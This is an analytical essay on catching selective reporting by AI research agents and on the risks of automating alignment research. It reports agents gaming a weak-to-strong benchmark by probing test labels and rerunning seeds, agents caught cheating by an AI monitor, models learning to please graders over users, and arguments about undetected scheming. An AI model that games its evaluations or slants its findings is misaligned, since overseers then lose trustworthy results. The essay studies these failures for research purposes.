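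The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because Alizadeh and colleagues studied rules that the agents chose to write themselves and did not test a rule imposed from outside. Claude Code seemed to neglect many of its own rules, so the analyst probably should not apply them. A short program that reads the estimates and prints the verdict would be safer.

A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. When told to confirm the hypothesis, Codex used either-or rules in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1. Such a rule counts a significant negative coefficient for either the stock or the flow of immigrants as support. If immigration has no effect and the two estimates are independent, accepting either one raises the chance of wrongly declaring support from 2.5% to about 5%. With twelve such estimates, the chance would be 26%. Reviewers therefore need to read the rule as well as check that it exists. Even a strict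 rule can give the wrong verdict if someone has chosen which estimates it uses.

### Testing on data the agent has not seen

Sample splitting removes the need to trust a report of how the agent searched the data. The researcher randomly sets aside part of the data and lets the agent explore the rest freely. She then commits to one analysis and runs it once on the part she set aside. If the test itself is sound, the p-value from that run is valid no matter how many analyses the agent tried.

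Splitting the data reduces statistical power. A planned test that would detect an effect 80% of the time in the full sample would detect it only about 51% of the time in half the sample. Gunsilius and colleagues also object that splitting restricts the agent's flexibility, because the agent can't use all the data to decide what to study.

Splitting the data can fail if the two parts aren't independent. The immigration data cover only 46 countries, and everyone surveyed in the same country and year has the same immigration level. If a researcher splits the respondents at random, both halves will contain the same countries and much the same accidental patterns, so the second half will tend to confirm a fluke. Splitting by country avoids this but leaves only 23 countries in each half. The agent must also have no access to the reserved file.

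### Adding up the evidence from several tests

Some hypotheses are too broad for a single test. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that tests several consequences of a hypothesis in turn. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses. In practice, the system tries to refute the null hypothesis:

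1. A design agent sees the names and descriptions of the available data, but no values. It proposes a pattern that should appear if the hypothesis is true, and a null hypothesis that the pattern is absent.
2. An LLM judge rejects proposals that have too little to do with the main hypothesis.
3. A second agent writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product is high enough, it declares the hypothesis supported. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a fixed limit.

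An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from betting one dollar against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, reinvesting the winnings in further bets brings no expected profit, so the chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is at most 10%. This limit holds even if the gambler checks her balance after each bet and stops whenever she likes. If a researcher instead keeps testing until an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is no longer limited to 5%.

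POPPER calculates e-values as

e = κp^(κ − 1),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p. Huang and colleagues illustrate the system with the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. Their published totals fit κ = 0.5 and imply that the third test, which gave no result, counted as 0.5:

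| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Matching gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Effects of common genetic variants | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Effects of rare mutations on immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, so the product of the e-values had to reach 10, and the hypothesis passed in the fourth round. The two unsuccessful rounds stayed in the calculation and cut the product to a quarter of what it would have been without them. Being able to add rounds makes it harder to pass in a single one. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and reaching 10 in one round takes a p-value of 0.0025.

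In tests on three sets of hypotheses, POPPER wrongly declared support in 8% to 10% of cases when the data columns were shuffled to remove real relationships. On the original data, it detected 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers counted as true. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, gave false positives in 17% to 31% of cases. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. That sample is too small to show that POPPER and human experts perform equally well.

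The guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, every pattern POPPER tests for is also absent, which is hard to check. The second round of the ZAP70 example may violate this assumption. T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and also make interleukin-2, so the activity of the related genes could rise and fall together across tissues even if ZAP70 did not regulate interleukin-2. Shuffling the columns removes this kind of correlation too, so the reported false-positive rates may be too low for real data.

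The LLM judge is supposed to catch such tests. Without it, false positives rose to at least 30% on both sets of biology hypotheses. The judge was somewhat lenient, passing 85% of a sample of proposals, while human raters passed 77%. The system also needs a capable model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model, produced false positives in 78% of cases on one set of biology hypotheses, while OpenAI's o1 produced them in 3%. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a user could still run the whole system several times and report only the run that passed.

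### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Often there are no fresh data, and a reader has only one published analysis. Miao and colleagues propose comparing it with other reasonable analyses of the same data. Their m-value measures how extreme the reported result is among them. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the comparison set, then

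m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

If 1,000 analyses pass review and 15 of them give a result at least as negative as the published one, the m-value is 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03.

Miao and colleagues build the comparison set with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They give AI agents opposing and neutral personas, record every analysis the agents try, repair errors, and keep the analyses that pass an AI review. One such set, the 4,392 immigration analyses mentioned earlier, cost about $100 and can be used for every published result on that question.

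One human analysis in the immigration study had a z-statistic of −12.2, so its ordinary p-value was practically zero. But its m-value was 0.03, because about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the comparison set, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%.

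Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but the human analyses could also look extreme for other reasons. About 20% of them used types of model that the agents never tried. An AI reviewer also corrected the errors it found in how the agents calculated uncertainty, and the human analyses don't appear to have had the same correction. An analysis that understates its standard error gets a larger z-statistic, so it would look extreme even if its author had run no other analyses.

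The m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison set. Rebuilding the set with GPT-5.4 in Codex did not change whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. But newer models hardly respond to personas, so they might explore a narrower range of analyses and make more published results look extreme. Someone could also add an extreme persona to make a favoured result look ordinary.

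Whether a result is typical or unusual doesn't settle whether it is right. Whoever reported an unusual result may have noticed a problem that everyone else missed, and all the analyses may share the same fluke because they use the same data.

### Replaying the agent

An AI agent can also repeat its work on different data without remembering the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a reported p-value for the agent's choice of analysis. Their selection multiplier, λ, is how often the agent chooses that analysis when it gives a p-value at least as low as the one originally reported, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one.

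On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.0252 and, when replayed, chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable samples of restaurants and 7.2% of the others. If the minimum wage had no effect, only 2.52% of datasets would be favourable, so the agent's overall rate of choosing this analysis would be

0.0252 × 12.6% + 0.9748 × 7.2% ≈ 7.3%.

The multiplier is 12.6 divided by 7.3, or about 1.72, and the corrected p-value is 0.043. This p-value is an estimate because the number of replays was limited, and its 95% upper bound is 0.052. Gunsilius and colleagues call a result significant only if the upper bound is below 0.05, so this result narrowly misses significance.

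In simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, the correction used 640 replays per trial and cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%. On real data with a fake or shuffled treatment, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%.

The replay correction also missed some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the correction detected an effect in 49% of trials, compared with 79% for a single planned test. Running the agents' finished code on new datasets of the same size would have detected an effect 68% of the time. New data are therefore the better choice if a researcher can get them. The replay correction needs only computing time, but it can use a lot, and the minimum-wage correction took 3,000 runs of the agent.

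The method makes several assumptions:

- The reported test would be valid if someone had planned it in advance.
- The researchers can divide the data into independent units, such as restaurants, which rules out an ordinary time series.
- The agent selects in a similar way on small samples and on the full data. The theory calls for samples that are a small fraction of the data, but the minimum-wage samples contained more than a third of the restaurants.
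- The agent chooses the original analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, none of the replays chose it again, and the method treated the result as non-significant.
- The agent describes its analysis accurately and recognises when another run has done the same thing.

Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the results and never changed it in response to them. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one that gives the lowest p-value. Replaying the agent with that prompt might give a multiplier of 1, because the agent made the same choice whatever the data showed. The researcher selected the result, and no one can rerun her choice as if she hadn't seen the other nine. The same problem arises if she runs one prompt ten times and keeps her favourite answer. The correction would also not cover the requests to Meta's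 agent to look for a good week or drop a bad date.

### Two different answers about the same analysis

Gunsilius and colleagues applied both methods to the analysis that GPT-6-Luna produced for the immigration brief, in which higher immigration went with lower support for helping the unemployed:

| | m-value | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The data | The agent and its prompt |
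| What changes | The analyses and the personas | The data |
| Result | m = 0.23 | λ = 2.42, raising p from 0.012 to 0.030 |

The replays showed clear selection, even though the result was not unusual by its m-value. About 12% of the 811 analyses the agents had tried, across 60 runs with different personas, were at least as negative as this result.

A result can be ordinary even if it was selected for what it showed. The agent picked the clearest of its six results, all of them negative, but plenty of other analyses gave equally negative results. Conversely, a researcher who always uses the same eccentric measure of immigration might get a very unusual result without having selected it, which would give a low m-value and a multiplier of 1.

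The corrected p-value and its upper bound both stayed below 0.05, so detecting selection did not overturn the result. Neither method can show whether immigration caused the lower support.

### What a reviewer can ask for now

Few reviewers will replay an agent hundreds of times, but they can ask for a project's complete logs, including abandoned runs and every version of the prompt. In the experiments described earlier, AI auditors were much better at spotting selection when they could see logs and code, although they also raised false alarms. A log of only the final session wouldn't show that a researcher had started over nine times. Ideally, the software would save the record automatically, so that its completeness doesn't depend on the researcher.

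The reviewer can also ask how many analyses the researcher and her agents ran, and have a program count them from the logs instead of relying on the agent's own total. When GPT-6.1-Sol analysed the full minimum-wage data with the state labels shuffled, the number of analyses per run ranged from 12 to 1,252 across 200 runs. A reader who learns that the only regression in a paper was one of 1,252 analyses has good reason to want more evidence.

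The most useful safeguard to request is a held-out test. The researcher would submit the finished code and a decision rule, and someone else would run the code once on data that neither she nor the agent had seen, such as a later survey wave or another hospital's records. If such data don't exist, an m-value, which costs about $100, would at least show whether other reasonable analyses give a similar answer. If the held-out test fails, the paper should report the failure, and any revised analysis will need new unseen data.

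## What the evidence implies for automating alignment research

New data can settle a dispute over a hospital treatment because doctors mostly agree on what to measure. People often disagree about what to measure in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers can check whether a model answers honestly in a test, but they want to know how it will behave outside the test and how a more capable successor will behave. AI companies nevertheless plan to have AI systems do a growing share of this research.

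### The plan and how far it has gone

The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines AI systems speeding up work on AI capabilities while safety work still depends on a few slow humans, who then run out of time. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that alignment needs help from AI. Carlsmith's milestone is AI systems that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could still check the work after that.

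AI already does much of the engineering. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. The company admits that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, 130 employees estimated a median fourfold gain in their output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower. In July, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not include this.

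The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

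Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and could publish its main conclusions freely, so Anthropic did not choose those conclusions. But readers can't check how METR reached them from the evidence, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result was not the one METR's staff had been expecting, which is somewhat reassuring.

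None of this evidence measures alignment research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. A company could double its speed on such tasks without getting better at deciding whether a model is safe.

### An alignment problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of automated alignment research. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. The experiment imitates this with two small language models. A weak "teacher" labels the training data, with many mistakes, and a stronger "student" learns from those labels. The task is to find a training method that makes the student perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

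In the main version, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. If w is the teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and m is the accuracy of a student trained with the new method, then

PGR = (m − w) / (c − w).

For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

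Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 comes from selecting lucky submissions. But the rise from 0.23 is so large that most of the gain on this dataset is probably real.

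The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one. On coding questions, they grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually right.
- They wrote and ran tests on the coding solutions, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
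- They trained a model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

The third trick is p-hacking on a computer cluster. None of the researchers had predicted any of the four tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still used the same tricks. Because the maths and coding questions were easy to exploit, Wen and colleagues kept them out of the search and used them only to check whether methods carried over to them.

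Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from chat and tested them on maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding, where the student's first guesses, which the method relies on, were much worse. They then tried a third idea, which estimates where the teacher's labels are wrong and corrects them, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models but improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They tried only one simple way of having the larger model assess each label, so a better attempt might succeed. The evidence so far is that the agents solved a small version of the problem, but nobody has shown that their solution works on a large one.

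In the development runs, the agents did best when each began with a different, loosely described direction. They did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work in practice. These runs were informal, but their results agree with what happened when people carried out the AI proposals from 2024.

### Ten failures and their benchmarks

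*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on problems closer to ordinary alignment work. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and making things up. For each fault, they tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

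For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost all of the open-ended audits in which another AI invents new scenarios. These results are much better evidence than the benchmark scores alone, but they don't show that the faults disappeared. On sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the distance to a perfect score, according to two figures from Chen and colleagues.

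Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers addressed. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

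The system has an unusually strict safeguard against post-hoc justification. Before training a model, the agent must write a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it. The system publishes this text unchanged alongside the result, so the agent can't invent a new rationale afterwards. Another AI checks that the code matches the description. This prevents HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) for any single method. However, readers may still see only the winning method's paper, and a rationale written in advance can still be wrong about why the method worked.

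An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model and hoped for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, and it could miss tricks that it doesn't regard as cheating.

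The check for side effects shows how a conclusion can be more favourable than the data behind it. Chen and colleagues write that the reported methods preserve general capability, but the score for following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception. These drops passed the check because it used only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Several of the tests shared a starting model, but even if each of the five models is counted only once, all five would drop by chance only about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues report all this in an appendix, where they say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

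In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimising for this audit, whereas in the main experiment the audit was an independent test. The gap might be wider on a test Sonnet had not optimised for.

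Another version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the evidence better. According to its limitations section, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

These experiments also suggest which human contributions agents can do without. In April 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 454* that choosing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played in the weak-to-strong experiment. By August, Chen and colleagues had found that 30 runs starting from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own. People still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and checked about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand.

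### Three kinds of alignment work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. For conceptual research, they mostly have to think about it. He counts mathematics as normal science, but a proof checker is at least as strict as a benchmark, so the first row below includes both.

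| Kind of work | Example | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a trusted score | Weak-to-strong training, or proving a theorem about an algorithm | Correct labels that the agent can't see, or a proof checker |
| Experiments whose measure people dispute | Testing whether a training method makes a model less deceptive | Another test, if people agree that it measures the same thing |
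| Conceptual arguments | Arguing that a method will still work on far more capable systems | Mostly other people's reasoning |

AI systems have done best on problems with a trusted score, including the mathematical problems described earlier. They typically fail by raising the score without improving the solution, as agents did with their tricks in the weak-to-strong experiment. Researchers can limit this by keeping the test data away from the agent and testing the winning method on a new dataset and a larger model.

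The studies of AI analysts are the better guide for experiments with a disputed measure. In a deception experiment, for example, somebody has to decide what counts as deception, which models to test and how to word the instructions for the LLM judge. Each decision can be defensible and still favour one answer. Claude Code's verdicts on immigration and LLM judges' verdicts on novelty both changed with the wording of the instructions. Most current work on deception and sycophancy in models uses disputed measures, even when it produces a clear score.

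Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. People have to judge them on paper, as reviewers first did with the 2024 proposals, and nobody can follow up with an experiment when the argument is about systems that don't exist yet.

### Would anyone notice a wrong answer?

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His plan starts with the research that experiments or formal proofs can check. AI systems would do a huge amount of this research, much of it to find better ways of evaluating the other kinds of alignment research. For example, researchers could study how a model's behaviour on tasks they can grade predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't.

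This would let people judge the process as well as the output. A reader can trust a physics textbook without following every derivation if she knows that its authors were competent and trying to be accurate. Carlsmith concedes that such evidence is harder to get about an AI than about a colleague, and that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is much more pessimistic. In a passage quoted in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he describes a laboratory that asks an early, powerful AI how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. The laboratory can't test the solution without building the dangerous system, and its staff have experience only with weaker models. They conclude that they have solved the problem and go ahead. This can happen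 without anyone lying or the AI plotting anything.

A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions* reasonably objects that if the AI's safety ideas only sound right, its ideas for making AI more capable should also only sound right, so no superintelligence would follow. One answer comes from a reply to Carlsmith on LessWrong, under *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Developers can ultimately check capability against measures like revenue or chip production, and can try again after a failure, but they rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. METR's findings fit this answer fairly well, because AI already seems to be speeding up progress on tasks with clear answers, where the bad ideas must be getting filtered out.

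AI systems that prove famous theorems can clearly produce more than slop, which counts against a blanket version of Wentworth's worry. But in mathematics they had a proof checker, and it is not yet known how good their work is without one.

*Training AI to do alignment research* describes a related worry that its author does not fully share. People want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they may reward an AI for repeating their own mistakes. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but perhaps not by enough to prevent this. The paper cites a 2021 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both made reasonable points about how suddenly AI progress would speed up, and informed readers could not tell who was right.

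The fullest statement of the pessimistic case in 2026 comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, assume that the AI researchers are not scheming and argue that the results could still be catastrophically misleading. They give several reasons why people might miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

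- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so several papers can be wrong for the same reason.
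- Some arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

The evidence on whether reviewers would notice is mixed. Most of the opposed reports in the persona experiment passed review, but the researchers in the shadow evaluations found serious faults in both papers. So experts can recognise weak AI work on a problem they have nearly solved themselves, but Wentworth and Bowkis et al. are worried about problems that nobody has solved.

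Chen and colleagues reply directly to the Institute's paper. They regard their experiment as comparatively safe because they used a benchmark, not a fallible human's judgment, to determine whether each method worked. That is a fair answer for the ten faults if the benchmarks measure the right thing. It doesn't apply to faults that have no benchmark, which Chen and colleagues list as the first way their approach could fail. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent before they reach these harder cases.

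### When ten papers count as one

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, all resting on the same assumption about how models work. The papers could share a blind spot even if each is sound on its own terms.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is as likely as not to be scheming before it is given ten tests, each from a different paper. A safe model would pass every test, while a scheming model would pass each one half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

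Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass everything. The probability of ten passes from a scheming model is then

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Ninety more papers of the same kind would leave it at 9%. One paper that tested the assumption would be worth more than all of them. An agent can write the ninety papers quickly, though, and a safety report that cites a hundred studies looks more convincing than one that cites ten.

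### Twenty-four tests of one method

Even a single paper can contain enough tests to support whatever its author hoped to find. Suppose an agent proposes a training method meant to reduce deceptive answers. It tries the method on three models with four sets of test questions, and an LLM judge scores the answers using two prompts. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 tests. None of these choices is suspicious, and trying several models and datasets is good practice.

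If the method does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant reduction anyway, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71,

provided the tests are independent. With the usual two-sided test, half of the flukes would show an increase in deception, and the chance of at least one favourable result would be about 46%. Either way, the agent could probably write a paper on the model and question set where the method "works".

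The 24 tests would not be independent in practice. Two prompts that score the same answers will mostly agree, and all the tests on one model share the luck of one training run. The average number of false positives is 24 × 5% = 1.2 however the tests overlap, but they arrive in different patterns:

| How the tests overlap | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number when there are any |
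|---|---|---|
| All 24 are independent | 71% | 1.7 |
| The two scoring prompts always agree | 46% | 2.6 |
| All eight tests on each model agree | 14% | 8.4 |

When tests overlap, a fluke is less likely, but it looks much more convincing if it happens. In the last row, a useless method that gets lucky on one model passes all eight tests on that model, and the agent can truthfully report that the result held across four datasets and two scoring methods. Readers should ask how many models the agent trained separately, since the other checks add little evidence.

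The statistical remedies described earlier address this kind of luck, but they can't fix a bad measure. Suppose the judge counts evasive answers as honest under both prompts, and the method teaches models to evade. All 24 tests would then show a significant improvement, as would tests on new models and questions, even though the models were no more honest. Someone would have to read the answers, or use a test that also penalises evasion, to discover the problem.

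The people running these tests often prefer a particular result too. A company that wants to release a model hopes to find that its training worked, and an instruction such as "show that the new method reduces deception" is close to the one that changed Claude Code's verdicts. A researcher can have the opposite incentive, because an alarming result can build her reputation, and she could search the same 24 tests for one. A neutral question and a fixed scoring prompt protect against both biases.

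Outside review can change a company's conclusion, or at least what it emphasizes. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The episode shows that two groups with access to much of the same private data could read it differently. It does not show that the August report was biased, because the evidence was ambiguous and new models had appeared since.

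### Learning to please the grader

Training may also give an AI system a preference about what to report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whoever grades them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

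This supports one step in Bowkis and colleagues' argument. If a company trains AI researchers on reviewers' approval, the models may learn to aim for approval even when it conflicts with what the company wanted. A paper that hides its weak point from reviewers would then serve the model's aim. The same tendency does less harm on a problem with a trusted score, because the surest way to score well is to solve the problem.

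However, the experiment did not involve any research papers. It used one training run, without the safety training that released models receive, and the researchers themselves created the conflict between grader and user. It can't show whether or how often current models slant their findings. The tricks in the weak-to-strong experiment don't settle this either, since the agents there had instructions to raise a score. A direct test would give a model the same flawed results several times, vary only what it believes its grader wants, and check whether it still reports the flaw in its paper.

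Bowkis and colleagues suggest other tests researchers could run now. An agent could take over a finished project partway through, with the original notes and code, so that researchers can compare its judgement with the human team's findings. Shadow evaluations already do something similar. Non-experts could use AI help to review work that experts can grade, which would show whether the help makes them better reviewers or only more confident ones. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own AI assistants, looks for them. Because the first team knows where every error is, it can count the ones the reviewers missed.
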